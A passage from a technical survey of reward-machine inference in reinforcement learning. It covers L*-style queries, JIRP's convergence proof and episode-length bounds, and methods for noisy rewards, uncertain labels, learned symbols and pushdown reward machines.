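| c, o, c | 0 | 1 |
| c, o, o | 1 | 1 |

The first three rows all differ, so each stands for a state. The other rows give the remaining transitions. For example, (c, c) has the same entries as c, so picking up coffee again doesn't change the state. Every row matches one of the three states, so the learner can build an automaton, which the teacher confirms. The learner needed eleven membership queries, including the trivial one for the empty sequence, and two equivalence queries. This automaton has one more state than the corresponding reward machine because it marks rewards on states rather than transitions.

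The number of queries grows only polynomially with the size of the smallest correct automaton and the length of the counterexamples, so a learner with a teacher avoids the NP-complete search. It also doesn't have to choose between candidate automata, because a finished table determines a single one. In the earlier example, the SAT solver could assign any effect to a second coffee pickup, whereas L* queries the teacher about it.

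### Answering the questions by acting

An agent in an environment has no teacher, so it can learn the reward for a label sequence only by producing that sequence. In their active method, Xu and colleagues therefore turn each membership query into a goal for exploration. They first convert the unknown reward machine into an automaton that accepts exactly the combinations of labels and rewards that the machine can produce. A query could then be whether the labels (c, c, o) would earn the rewards (0, 0, 1).

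The agent checks its stored traces before it explores. If a trace begins with the query's labels and rewards, the answer is yes, and if the same labels earned different rewards, the answer is no. Otherwise, the agent explores with the temporary machine described earlier, which in this case gives a reward of 1 for the first c, the next c and then o. These rewards make the right sequence more likely, but the machine ignores all other labels, so the agent can also collect all three rewards with (c, blank, c, o), which doesn't answer the query.

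Some queries have no answer. On the six-cell floor, L* immediately queries the sequence o, but no episode can begin with o because the office is two steps from the start. The agent provisionally records the answer as "no". If the sequence is unattainable, this does no harm because the answer never affects a reward. If the sequence is merely difficult to produce, the "no" may be wrong, in which case the agent builds its next hypothesis on a false entry, which remains until the sequence occurs by chance.

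The agent tests its hypothesis by running ordinary episodes instead of using an equivalence query, in which a learner asks a teacher whether its hypothesis is correct. A counterexample shows that the hypothesis is wrong, but the agent never receives the confirmation that ends learning with Angluin's teacher.

Besides the office tasks, on which the active agent did better than JIRP, Xu and colleagues tested both on two tasks modelled on Minecraft, with ten runs each:

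| Task | Active agent reaches an optimal policy | JIRP with SAT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hammer: string, stone, iron, stone, workbench | after about 190,000 steps | not within 400,000 steps |
| Spear: string, stone, wood, string, workbench | after about 170,000 steps | not within 250,000 steps |

JIRP might have succeeded with more training. But both tasks have five stages, and the longest Minecraft tasks in JIRP's own experiments had four. Longer sequences are harder to complete by accident, so one would expect directed exploration to help most on tasks this long.

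Gaon and Brafman also combined L* with reinforcement learning, but their agent learns no separate policy for answering queries. It follows the requested sequence action by action, and if the run deviates from that sequence, it tries again in a later episode. Their automata read the environment's states and actions directly, so nobody has to define high-level events, but the agent must reproduce much more specific sequences.

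How well L* works depends on how reliably the agent can carry out a sequence of actions. Gaon and Brafman first tested it on a choice between slot machine arms, where one reward required playing arm 1 four times in a row and then arm 3. Every action succeeds in this task, so the agent can answer any membership query directly, and L* did much better than state merging with EDSM. They then used a robot whose moves go in the intended direction only 60% of the time. At that rate, ten moves in a row all succeed in about 0.6% of attempts. One task rewarded the robot for picking fruit after cleaning up all the stains. L* made no significant progress and produced a large automaton that fitted only the particular map, while EDSM combined with the learning algorithm R-max reached a good policy after about 8 million steps. On a task with a short pattern, picking fruit right after two moves to the right,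 L* found the optimal policy and EDSM did not. Gaon and Brafman conclude that L* is better suited to short, simple reward rules.

### What a preference for small machines assumes

Choosing the smallest machine is reasonable if the implemented reward depends on the labels in a simple way. If every fifth delivery earned a bonus, the correct machine would need to count deliveries, and the agent would keep using a smaller machine without the bonus until it had made five deliveries in one episode. When there is little evidence, the smallest machine tends to treat different histories as the same, as H₁ did when it rewarded every visit to the office.

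This assumption is about R rather than U. A programming error can make R more complicated than the designer intended, for example by giving an extra reward in some rare situation. The smallest machine may then match the intended objective at first, but only because the agent hasn't yet encountered the error. When it does, the reward contradicts H, and the agent adds the error to its hypothesis as it would any other fact about R.

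The number of states is also a crude measure of simplicity. The machine that counts blank steps has as many states as the one that tracks coffee, although a person would find the second far more natural. Rule length can distinguish them. In ISA's notation, the coffee rule needs two transitions with one condition each, "coffee" to reach the second state and "office" to go from there to the goal. Counting blank steps needs three transitions and five conditions, because "blank" means "no coffee and no office" and the automaton has to switch in both directions. If the sample contains the two earlier traces and all their unfinished prefixes, the coffee rule is the shortest one that fits. That result depends on which events the designer named. If "odd number of steps" were an event, a counting rule could be just as short.

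A minimal machine can predict every reward correctly without helping the agent reach the optimal reward. Neider and colleagues demonstrate this with a taxi that must carry a passenger from A to B. One label means that the passenger is standing at B, which happens only when the taxi has succeeded. The smallest machine gives a reward of 1 for this label and 0 for everything else. Its predictions are always right, so the agent inferred a machine once and never revised it. But neither the taxi's observations nor the machine's state records whether the passenger is on board, and the agent failed to reach the optimal reward. It succeeded when a person's advice led it to a larger machine that predicts the same rewards but has a separate state for the time after the pickup.

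## What the convergence proof guarantees and what it assumes

Xu and colleagues prove that if a JIRP agent's episodes last at least 2^(|M|+1)(|A|+1) − 1 steps, then with probability 1 H comes to agree with R on every attainable label sequence. Here |M| is the number of environment states and |A| is the number of states in the machine that generates the rewards. Under the same condition, the agent's policy becomes optimal for R, whether or not R matches the designer's objective. Both results hold in the limit, as the number of episodes goes to infinity. The theorem doesn't give a number of episodes that is sufficient, and the agent cannot tell when it has reached either result.

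### Why the revisions stop

The proof begins with exploration. With four actions and ε = 0.1, the agent takes any given action with probability at least 0.1 / 4 = 0.025, whatever its Q-values are. In every episode, it therefore has a probability of at least 0.025⁴, about 4 in 10 million, of taking a particular four-step route on the six-cell coffee floor. If moves can go wrong, this probability is smaller but still positive. As the number of episodes grows without limit, the probability that the agent has never taken the route falls to zero.

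Xu and colleagues conclude that the agent explores every attainable sequence at least once, which is slightly too weak for the rest of the proof. The agent may first come across a sequence while its hypothesis predicts the rewards correctly, and so store nothing. If it later adopts a hypothesis that is wrong about that sequence, it has to come across the sequence again. Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, prove the stronger statement for a similar loop. As long as ε stays above some fixed positive value, the agent produces infinitely often every attainable sequence that fits into an episode. Their argument doesn't depend on which hypothesis the agent holds, so it also works for JIRP.

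The next part of the proof concerns the series of hypotheses that the agent adopts. Four facts follow from the way JIRP stores traces and infers machines:

1. Every counterexample is new. The current hypothesis reproduces all stored traces, so a trace that it gets wrong can't be in the sample yet.
2. Hypotheses never shrink. A new machine has to fit all the old traces as well as the new one. If it had fewer states than the current machine, the current machine would not have been minimal.
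3. No hypothesis returns. Every later machine reproduces the trace that refuted the earlier one.
4. No hypothesis has more states than the true machine. The true machine reproduces every trace in the sample, so the smallest machine that does so can't be larger.

If there are only finitely many machines with at most |A| states, an agent that never repeats a machine must eventually stop revising its hypothesis. For the coffee task, with three labels, two possible rewards and at most two states, there are 8 + 4,096 = 4,104 machines, so the agent can revise its hypothesis at most 4,103 times. In the earlier example, it reached H₃ after three revisions.

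The number of possible machines is finite only if the set of possible rewards is finite. Xu and colleagues allow any real number as an output, so there are infinitely many machines with even one state. Neider and colleagues avoid this by allowing only rewards that occur in the sample, because a finite machine can output only finitely many different rewards. The count also depends on minimality, so |A| no longer limits the number of revisions when state merging is used.

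Suppose the agent has made its last revision and H still disagrees with R on some attainable sequence. If at least one such sequence fits into an episode, the agent will eventually produce it and have to revise H again, which contradicts the assumption that it had finished. Under that condition, the final H must agree with R on every attainable sequence.

From then on, the pair of position and machine state works as an ordinary state, and the standard convergence theorem for Q-learning applies. It requires the agent to keep trying every action in every such state, and the learning rate to shrink towards zero, but not too fast. Q-values left over from wrong hypotheses don't affect the limit. The theorem covers the policy that always chooses the highest-valued action, but the agent still takes random actions, so its average return can stay somewhat below the optimum.

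### Where the episode length comes from

The proof requires a disagreement short enough to occur within one episode. To bound its length, Xu and colleagues build an automaton that describes the environment and a reward machine together. A sequence of labels can leave the agent in any of several environment states, so the automaton tracks the set of possible states. An environment with |M| states has 2^|M| such sets. The reward machine contributes its |A| states plus one for rewards it would not give, so the combined automaton has 2^|M|(|A|+1) states.

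Two automata that accept different sets of sequences must, by a standard result, disagree on some sequence no longer than their combined number of states minus one. With four environment states and a two-state machine, each automaton has at most 16 × 3 = 48 states, so any two that differ must disagree on a sequence of at most 48 + 48 − 1 = 95 steps. For a 9 by 12 grid and a three-state machine, the same formula gives a bound of about 2.6 × 10³³ steps, whereas the experiment on that grid used episodes of at most 1,000 steps.

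A simpler argument gives a much lower limit. In a shortest sequence on which H and R disagree, each step starts from a combination of three states: the environment's, H's and the true machine's. If the same combination occurred twice, the steps in between could be cut out. The remaining steps would still be a possible run, because the environment's next state depends only on its current state and the action. Both machines would also read the last label in the same states as before, so they would still disagree. But this run would be shorter than the shortest one, which is impossible. No combination can therefore occur twice, so the length is at most the product of the three numbers of states. Corazza and colleagues give this argument and credit Neider and co-authors with an earlier bound of the same form.

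| Environment | Environment states | Machine states | Steps required by JIRP's theorem | Steps required by the product bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest example | 4 | 2 | 95 | 16 |
| Six-cell coffee floor | 6 | 2 | 383 | 24 |
| Office grid | 108 | 3 | 2.6 × 10³³ | 972 |

Both bounds are for the worst case. On the six-cell floor, the machine that counts blank steps gives a different output from the true machine after only three steps, on the sequence (blank, blank, o).

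The office experiment's 1,000-step episodes meet the lower bound for a task that needs three machine states, but they are too short for two of the four office tasks. Those two require four visits in order and so need at least four states, for which the bound is 108 × 4 × 4 = 1,728 steps. On the 21 by 21 Minecraft grid, the bound is 1,764 steps even for a two-state machine, and the episodes lasted at most 400.

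Short episodes limit the guarantee about H but don't remove it. The agent still runs out of hypotheses, and the final one agrees with R on every attainable sequence that fits into an episode. It may be wrong about longer sequences, which the agent never experiences. The guarantee about the policy is harder to extend to short episodes, because the return in the theorem has no step limit.

### What fails without each assumption

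The theorem assumes that the sequence of labels determines the rewards. Suppose both coffee machines have the label c, but the agent is rewarded only for bringing the office coffee from the machine in the top row. If the agent goes up twice, goes right, bumps into the wall and goes down into the office, the labels are (blank, c, blank, blank, o) and the final reward is 1. If it instead bumps into the wall at the start, fetches coffee on the bottom row, goes back left, then up and right, the labels are the same but the final reward is 0. No reward machine can reproduce both traces, so once both are in the sample, the solver finds no solution for any number of states, and JIRP's search for a larger machine never ends.

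A detector error can cause the same breakdown. If the detector misses the coffee once on the best route, the agent records (blank, o) with rewards (0, 1), but the sample may already contain (blank, o) with rewards (0, 0). A consistent error can be harmless. If the detector always reports "tea" for coffee, the agent only infers a machine with "tea" in place of "coffee". In *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022), the agent must estimate the labels from uncertain observations. The paper's convergence theorem keeps JIRP's episode length and also assumes that the estimated labels become correct after finitely many episodes. The next section covers methods for noisy rewards and labels that relax these assumptions in other ways.

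The proof also assumes that a finite machine can represent the reward. Suppose the agent can carry any number of coffees, and each visit to the office delivers one of them for a reward of 1. A machine for this reward needs a separate state for every number of coffees the agent might be carrying. Limiting episode length makes the number of states finite, but raising the limit increases it. For the theorem to apply, episodes must then be longer, which requires more states.

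The environment's next state must depend only on the state the agent observes and the action the agent takes. The taxi described earlier violates this condition because it can't observe whether the passenger is on board. In that case, the theorem's conclusion about H held, but its conclusion about the policy did not.

Finally, the agent must never stop exploring. Suppose delivering coffee usually gives a reward of 1, but gives 5 if the agent has picked up coffee twice. The agent could earn the 5 by bumping into the wall at the coffee machine before it goes to the office. With γ = 0.9, this route has a return of 5 × 0.81 = 4.05, compared with 0.9 for the direct route. An agent that learns the direct route first and then sets ε to zero will make the same two moves in every episode. All its predictions will be correct, and it will never find the better route.

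Exploration can also fade too quickly, even if it never stops. Suppose ε = 1/n in the *n*th episode, there are four actions, and the only disagreement appears when the agent takes two particular actions that its policy never favours. The agent takes both in the *n*th episode with probability 1/(16*n*²). These probabilities sum to π²/96, or about 0.10, over all episodes, so the agent has at most about a 10% chance of ever seeing the disagreement. This is why Corazza and colleagues require a fixed minimum for ε.

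### What a run of correct predictions shows

In practice, training ends after finitely many episodes, and the hypothesis may have made no mistakes for a long time. Suppose the agent follows a fixed policy, including any random actions, and each episode reveals a disagreement with probability *p*. The probability that *n* independent episodes all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.001, an agent with a wrong hypothesis would have a 37% chance of predicting every reward correctly for 1,000 episodes. It would need about 3,000 episodes for a 95% chance of finding the error.

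The same calculation gives an upper limit on *p* after *n* episodes without a mismatch. Values above roughly 3/*n* are implausible, meaning that they would have produced a mismatch with more than 95% probability. For 1,000 episodes the limit is 0.3%. But *p* is specific to the policy the agent followed during those episodes. The same hypothesis may fail much more often under another policy, and a small *p* does not indicate how much reward the agent is missing.

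*p* gets smaller the further the evidence lies from the agent's usual route. The table assumes four actions and ε = 0.1, and counts the steps at which the agent must take a particular action its policy doesn't favour. It treats the other steps as certain.

| Unfavoured actions needed | Probability per episode | Chance that 1,000 episodes miss the error | Episodes for a 95% chance of finding it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
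| 1 | 0.025 | practically zero | about 120 |
| 2 | 0.000625 | 54% | about 4,800 |
| 3 | 0.000016 | 98% | about 192,000 |

As the agent gets better at acting under H, it sees less of what could refute H. Early in training it produces many different label sequences, often by accident. Once its Q-values have settled, most episodes follow the same route, and H has usually predicted the rewards on that route correctly many times. In the example with the larger reward for two coffees, an untrained agent often bumps into walls and may well pick up coffee twice, while a trained agent goes directly to the office unless a random action interferes. A thousand episodes from late in training can therefore be weaker evidence for H than a thousand from the beginning.

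### Guarantees after a finite number of steps

Other work in reinforcement learning does estimate how much experience an agent needs. Under a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee, the agent's policy will, with a chosen probability, come within a chosen margin of the optimum after a certain amount of experience. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, gives the standard rate for problems small enough for a table. Apart from logarithmic factors, the amount of experience is proportional to the number of states, the number of actions and the cube of the episode length, divided by the square of the margin. Halving the margin therefore requires four times as much experience. If the agent knows the reward machine, one can apply such results by treating each pair of environment state and machine state as a single state.

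Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes*, improve on this for rewards that depend on the past. Their algorithm, QR-Max, learns the environment's transitions separately from the reward machine's, so it doesn't have to relearn the environment for each machine state. On a grid with 108 cells, four actions and three machine states, a standard method must learn 108 × 4 × 3 = 1,296 combinations. QR-Max must learn 108 × 4 = 432 for the environment and 108 × 3 = 324 for the machine, and if the machine has no randomness, it needs to observe each of the 324 only once. Trapasso and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the number of steps on which the agent's policy is not close to optimal grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. In a version of the office task, QR-Max reached an optimal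 policy after about 24,000 steps on average, while QRM, which had the full machine from the start, needed about 225,000.

QR-Max doesn't need to know the machine's rules in advance, but it must observe the machine's current state at every step. A JIRP agent has only its own hypothesis about that state. Trapasso and colleagues exclude hidden states from their theorem and leave inferring them to future work.

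Related results also give the learner information that JIRP lacks, such as the reward machine or the objective. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (2024) bounds how much reward an agent loses while learning, compared with one that knows the environment and the rewards. Trapasso and colleagues say this line of work typically assumes a known machine. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, study objectives that a person has written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. Even with the objective given, the numbers of states and actions are not enough for a PAC bound, so their bound also depends on another parameter of the environment.

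*Tractable Offline Learning of Regular Decision Processes* (2024) comes closer to the problem of an unknown machine. It gives a PAC guarantee for environments in which both the rewards and the next observation may depend on the past in a way that a finite automaton can track. Earlier bounds depended on a parameter that measures how easily the automaton's states can be distinguished from data. The new algorithm avoids this parameter, which in some simple environments shrinks exponentially as the number of states grows. However, the algorithm learns offline from data already collected, whereas a JIRP agent has to collect its own.

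A similar guarantee for JIRP would need a further assumption, such as that partial progress earns a reward. Without one, an environment might have two buttons and give a reward of 1 only for pressing them in one secret order of 20 presses. A machine with about 20 states describes this reward, but there are 2²⁰ possible orders, slightly over a million. A wrong attempt earns 0 throughout, so it rules out only that order. Any agent would need about half a million attempts on average, however it infers machines. No bound that grows only polynomially with the number of machine states can therefore hold in general. Corazza and colleagues, whose algorithm uses the same SAT-based inference as JIRP, also prove convergence only in the limit.

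### JIRP's experiments and later comparisons

In their 2020 paper, Xu and colleagues tested JIRP on the driving task described earlier, four office tasks and four tasks modelled on Minecraft. Two of the office tasks were to deliver coffee and to deliver mail. The other two each required a sequence of four visits, such as office, coffee, office and mail. In the Minecraft tasks, the agent had to make a plank, a stick, a bow or a bridge by collecting materials and using tools in the right order. In the office and Minecraft worlds, but not in the driving task, a move could slip to either of two neighbouring cells, with a probability of 5% each.

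The experiments compared JIRP with two methods that don't infer a reward machine. One was Q-learning with a record of which labels had occurred. The other was a hierarchical method, in which one part of the agent chose which label to aim for next and neural networks chose the moves. Each result comes from ten runs, and the office and Minecraft figures are averages over four tasks.

| Setting | Longest episode | JIRP reaches an optimal policy | Both other methods |
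| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driving | 100 steps | within 100,000 steps | almost no reward in up to 2 million steps |
| Office | 1,000 steps | within 150,000 steps | 60% of the optimal reward within 200,000 steps |
| Minecraft | 400 steps | within 400,000 steps | 50% of the optimal reward within 600,000 steps |

The paper's introduction gives 60% for Minecraft as well, so the last figure is uncertain.

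Part of JIRP's advantage comes from the choice of tasks. A record of which labels have occurred can't represent order or repetition. In the sequence office, coffee, office, mail, the record contains "office" and "coffee" both before and after the second office visit, so Q-learning can't tell whether to go to the office or to the mail next. A reward machine has separate states for the two situations. The comparison shows the value of a suitable memory, but not how much time the agent loses by inferring it. Measuring that loss would require comparing JIRP with QRM using the true machine. Neider and colleagues state that methods that infer the machine necessarily converge more slowly than methods that know it.

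The theorem doesn't cover these runs because they used state merging. In later work on active queries, Xu and colleagues found that the new agent learned more efficiently than recent baseline methods in the environments they tested.

*Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Automatically Learning to Compose Subtasks* (2024) used JIRP as a baseline in office and Minecraft tasks, some of which rewarded partial success. In one, the agent received 1 for each package it brought to the office and a bonus of 5 for bringing all of them. JIRP generally learned better when the only reward was a yes-or-no signal at the end of the episode. DeepSynth, another method that infers an automaton, adapted better to other kinds of reward. One likely reason is that JIRP's machine has to reproduce every intermediate reward exactly, which can require more states and revisions.

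Corazza and colleagues tested exact inference on a different problem. In their simulated therapy task, a patient's symptoms tend to worsen until the agent has made four visits to gene sites in the right order, two of them to the same site, and tend to improve afterwards. The agent can't observe this change directly and has to infer an automaton for its cause. It can check its hypothesis only against occasional signs, such as a rise in symptoms, which can happen only before the change. JIRP gets more evidence because it can check the reward at every step. Over 50 runs, the therapy agent found the correct sequence and did as well as one that knew the cause from the start. Ordinary Q-learning failed to trigger the change in 58% of the evaluation episodes. The task's grid had only 25 cells, and a person had to specify in advance which signs belong to which phase.

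## Noisy rewards, wrong event labels and rewards no hypothesis can express

JIRP treats any difference between a predicted and an observed reward as proof that H is wrong. This rule fails when rewards vary at random. Suppose that delivering coffee gives a reward drawn uniformly from 0.8 to 1.2. An agent delivers coffee by three routes with different labels and receives 1.03, 0.94 and 1.11. Because a reward machine's outputs are fixed, it can reproduce all three rewards only if it is in a different state at the end of each route. A fourth route will almost certainly give a different reward and require a fourth state. The hypothesis grows with every new route and still mispredicts the next reward. If the agent repeats a route, the labels are the same but the reward differs, so no reward machine of any size can fit both traces.

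One remedy is to average out the noise before inferring anything. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* tests this as a baseline. After each counterexample, the agent stops learning and repeats the same trajectory until it can estimate the mean reward at each step. It then passes the means to JIRP's inference method. This works only if the agent can reproduce the whole trajectory, which may take many attempts when actions don't always have their intended effect.

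### Predicting a mean and a tolerance

The paper instead proposes SRMI (stochastic reward machine inference), an algorithm that needs no repetition. It infers a stochastic reward machine, which outputs a probability distribution on each transition, and the environment draws the reward from that distribution. The optimal policy depends only on the means of these distributions, so the agent doesn't have to learn their exact shapes. But it must know in advance how far a reward can lie from its mean, for example from a sensor's specified error. This bound is the tolerance, which is 0.2 in the coffee example. A trace now agrees with H if every observed reward lies within the tolerance of the mean that H predicts.

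The agent can resolve some disagreements by shifting a predicted mean, but others require a new machine. Suppose H has one state and predicts 0 for every label. The first delivery earns a reward of 0.93, so the agent keeps the single state and raises its prediction for the office to 0.93. The next delivery earns 1.15, which is another counterexample because it differs from the prediction by 0.22, more than the allowed 0.2. Any prediction from 0.95 to 1.13 would be within 0.2 of both rewards, so the agent shifts its prediction to the midpoint, 1.04. It then walks into the office without coffee and receives 0. No single prediction is within 0.2 of all three rewards, so the agent has to infer a machine with a second state.

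For this inference, SRMI adapts JIRP's logical formula. The reward on each transition becomes an unknown real number, which must lie within the tolerance of every reward recorded for that transition in the sample. The agent therefore uses a solver that handles arithmetic as well as logic, and again looks for the smallest machine.

The solver may return any mean in the permitted range, which can be very wide because a single tolerance has to cover the noisiest reward in the environment. If rewards for one label range from 0 to 1 and those for another from 10 to 100, the tolerance is 45, and a predicted mean of −44 for the first label would pass the test. After each revision, the agent therefore recalculates every mean from its full record of episodes, skipping those inconsistent with the new machine. It uses the midpoint between the lowest and highest reward on each transition, because an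 ordinary average could differ from one of these extremes by more than the tolerance. If the noise is lopsided, the midpoint differs from the true mean, so the agent uses midpoints for testing traces and averages for learning its policy.

SRMI provably converges to a machine with the correct means, and so to an optimal policy, as long as the noise in one reward can't completely hide another. Formally, any two reward distributions that fit together inside an interval twice as wide as the tolerance must have the same mean. Uniform rewards on [0.1, 0.2] and on [0, 1] violate this assumption. The wider range sets the tolerance at 0.5, so a prediction of 0.5 agrees with every reward from either distribution, although the first has a mean of 0.15. The range [0.1, 0.9] also lies inside [0, 1], but uniform rewards on either range have a mean of 0.5, so confusing them does no harm.

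A violation matters only if the agent needs memory to tell the two rewards apart. If the rewards come with different labels, even a one-state machine predicts each separately, and the recalculated means approach 0.15 and 0.5. But if they come with the same label after different histories, no counterexample ever makes the agent add the state needed to separate them.

The paper tests SRMI on two tasks, with ten runs per algorithm. In Mining, the agent must find equipment, then gold or platinum, and take the metal to a marketplace without stepping into a trap. Harvest is a farming cycle of planting, watering, harvesting and selling, with a penalty for breaking the order. The average reward depends on whether conditions are good, medium or bad at harvest time.

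| Task | SRMI | Averaging over repeated trajectories | JIRP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mining | reaches an optimal policy first, with a reward of 1 | slower, with 20 repetitions per counterexample | runs out of time |
| Harvest | learns the optimal policy | never finishes collecting 5 samples per counterexample | runs out of time |

Averaging fails on Harvest because the labels there record every detail of a step, so the agent rarely sees the same trace twice. Without noise, the three algorithms do equally well on both tasks, so the tolerance doesn't hurt performance when the agent doesn't need it. Two small tasks are limited evidence, though, and the method depends on knowing the noise bound. It also relies on errors cancelling out. An error that always pushes a reward in the same direction becomes part of R, and H reproduces it.

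### Believing the wrong labels

Like JIRP, SRMI assumes that the labels are correct. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies in Environments with Partially Known Semantics* (Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues, 2022) extends JIRP to agents with unreliable sensors. The agent stores the probability that each event is true at each place and updates it with Bayes' rule after every sensor reading. If the probability starts at 50% and a sensor that is right 90% of the time reports the event twice, the probability rises to 90% and then to about 99%. The label for a place includes every event with a probability of at least 50%.

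If the labels changed after every reading, the agent could not compare old traces with new ones, so it learns under one fixed set of beliefs while updating a second set. When the two sets differ by more than a chosen threshold, the agent adopts the updated beliefs and discards its hypothesis, its Q-values and its entire sample.

Until the beliefs are right, there may be no correct hypothesis to find. Verginis and colleagues show this with an office of ten cells, in which the agent receives a reward of 1 for bringing coffee to the office without touching an obstacle:

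| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top row, actual | start | coffee | – | – | – |
| Top row, believed | start | coffee, obstacle | – | office | – |
| Bottom row, actual | – | obstacle | obstacle | office | – |
| Bottom row, believed | – | coffee | office, obstacle | office | – |

The agent goes right along the top row to column 4, then down into the real office, and receives the reward. It believes it touched an obstacle in column 2 and reached the office before the last step. The machine that generates the rewards would predict 0 for these labels.

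No other machine can fit the believed labels either. Suppose that in another episode the agent reaches column 4 of the top row and bumps into the wall instead of going down. The believed labels are the same as before, ending in "office, office", but the last reward is 0. Verginis and colleagues warn that the inference step may then build larger and larger machines. They suggest limiting the number of states and falling back on the last valid machine. Someone has to choose this limit without knowing the task. The limit can exclude the correct machine if it is too low, or make the search very slow if it is too high.

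### Keeping the uncertainty

A cut-off at 50% treats an event with a probability of 51% like one with 99%. Prob-IRM, an algorithm by Parac and colleagues, keeps the probabilities. Their office grid has 108 cells, two of which contain a coffee machine. If the coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not there is coffee, a report of coffee has only about a 65% chance of being correct. Cells without coffee are so much more common that they produce about a third of these reports.

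After the report, the agent is therefore unsure of the reward machine's state, and assigns a probability of 65% to "has coffee" and 35% to "no coffee". A neural network chooses the next action from these probabilities and the agent's position.

To infer a machine, the agent first turns each uncertain trace into ten definite ones by randomly deciding whether each event occurred at each step, according to the event's probability. It then runs ILASP, the rule-learning program from ISA, to find the machine that minimises the length of its rules plus a penalty for each example it classifies wrongly. Definite traces that come up often carry higher penalties, so ILASP can leave an unlikely trace unexplained if covering it would take too many rules. The penalties also give more weight to rare outcomes, such as reaching the goal, which an untrained agent seldom does.

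A single trace can no longer refute the hypothesis, so Prob-IRM needs a different rule for starting a revision. It assumes that the agent always knows whether an episode reached the goal, reached a dead end or remained unfinished. At the end of each episode, the agent records an error of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it had assigned to the actual outcome. The error is about 0.1 if *p* was 90%, and 2.3 if it was 10%. When the average error since the last revision exceeds 0.6, which corresponds to a *p* of about 55%, the agent runs ILASP again. It adopts the new machine only if it scores better than the current one, and then waits for a minimum number of episodes before revising again. With these precautions, the choice of threshold made little difference in the experiments.

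This test is coarser than JIRP's because it compares the outcome of an episode with a belief, whereas JIRP compares every reward with a prediction. Parac and colleagues fix the rewards in advance at 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for a dead end and 0 otherwise. Prob-IRM therefore handles uncertain labels but not noisy rewards. The reverse is true of SRMI.

In the main experiments, only the sensors for a task's first event could be unreliable, and their reports were correct with a probability of 100%, 90% or 80%. Parac and colleagues compared Prob-IRM with ISA, which treats every sensor reading as correct, and with a recurrent neural network, which learns its own summary of the past. As a reference, they also trained an agent with a correct, handwritten reward machine.

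| Task | Prob-IRM | ISA | Recurrent network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coffee | as good as the handwritten machine at all three levels | good without noise, much worse with it | never reliable |
| Coffee and mail | as good as the handwritten machine at all three levels | good without noise, much worse with it | fails |
| Visit A, B, C and D in order | succeeds at 100% and 90%, less reliable at 80% | good without noise, does not converge with it | fails |
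| Touch four moving balls in order | succeeds at all three levels | fails even without noise | makes no progress |

ISA may have failed the last task without noise because of the experimental setup. ISA solved this task in earlier work, but here it received all conflicting examples at once, and ILASP ran out of time.

Longer tasks are harder for Prob-IRM. With reports that are correct 80% of the time, it did well on sequences of up to three visits, worse on four and very badly on five. Longer tasks leave more room for errors, so the agent collects fewer successful traces with correct labels. ILASP's computation also takes up more of the training time, rising from less than 0.01% on the coffee task to an average of 27% on four visits at the 80% level, and 75% in the worst run.

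Parac and colleagues describe three limitations. The first is that the agent can become more confident without learning anything new. If it stays beside the presumed coffee machine for two more steps and receives the same report each time, its belief that it has coffee rises from 65% to 88% and then to 96%. The calculation treats the repeated reports as independent evidence, although they may all come from the same mistake.

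The second limitation also appeared in the taxi task, where the smallest machine had no state for a step the agent had to carry out. Similarly, if the agent can't enter the office until it has visited the coffee machine, Prob-IRM learns a machine that rewards only reaching the office.

Prob-IRM can return to a hypothesis that it has already rejected, which is impossible in JIRP. In one task, the agent can succeed by visiting either A or B. An extra rule adds a penalty of 6, and the penalties for leaving all the examples unexplained add up to 10. While each kind of success carries a penalty below 6, leaving one unexplained results in a smaller penalty than adding a rule for it. If the agent keeps alternating between A and B, it can switch forever between a machine that accepts only A and one that accepts only B. But the switches soon become very rare, and the hundredth takes about 500 million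 new traces.

### Learning the labels from the rewards

Prob-IRM still needs a person to define the events. *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (Dewidar and Umili, 2025) removes this requirement. A neural network converts each raw observation, such as a 64×64-pixel image, into probabilities over a few symbols that have no meaning at first. Two tables of adjustable numbers replace the reward machine's transitions and outputs. The agent runs recorded episodes through the system, compares the predicted rewards with the observed ones, and adjusts the network and tables together to reduce the difference. Because a mismatch is a matter of degree, one episode changes the hypothesis slightly instead of refuting it.

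In experiments with five runs per task, this agent generally earned more reward than agents with recurrent networks. Its advantage was largest on tasks with items to avoid, possibly because each violation brought an immediate penalty. Dewidar and Umili gave it the true number of symbols, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. Training also gives the symbols no meaning beyond their use in predicting rewards, so a person reading the learned machine must still work out which symbol, if any, stands for the coffee machine.

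### Rewards that need unlimited memory

Correct labels and exact rewards are not enough if no finite machine can represent the reward. An example is an agent that can carry any number of coffees and earns a reward of 1 for each one it delivers.

A JIRP agent in this environment never finishes revising its reward machine, unless a limit on episode length also limits how many coffees it can carry. However many coffees the machine can track, the agent will eventually carry more and find a counterexample, and the machine will have to grow. Each hypothesis works for the loads the agent has already tried, but none contains the simple rule a person would write down, which is to count the coffees.

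Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*, add a stack to the reward machine. A stack is an unlimited memory in which the machine can read, add or remove symbols only at the top. To track the coffees, the machine adds a symbol at each pickup and removes one at each delivery. A visit to the office gives a reward of 1 if there is a symbol to remove.

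The stack can also record the order of events. In the maze task, the agent has to find a treasure and return by the same path. If it goes up, up and right to the treasure, the machine stores these three moves with "right" on top. The agent must then go left, down and down, and the machine removes one symbol for each correct move. Four machine states are enough for paths of any length.

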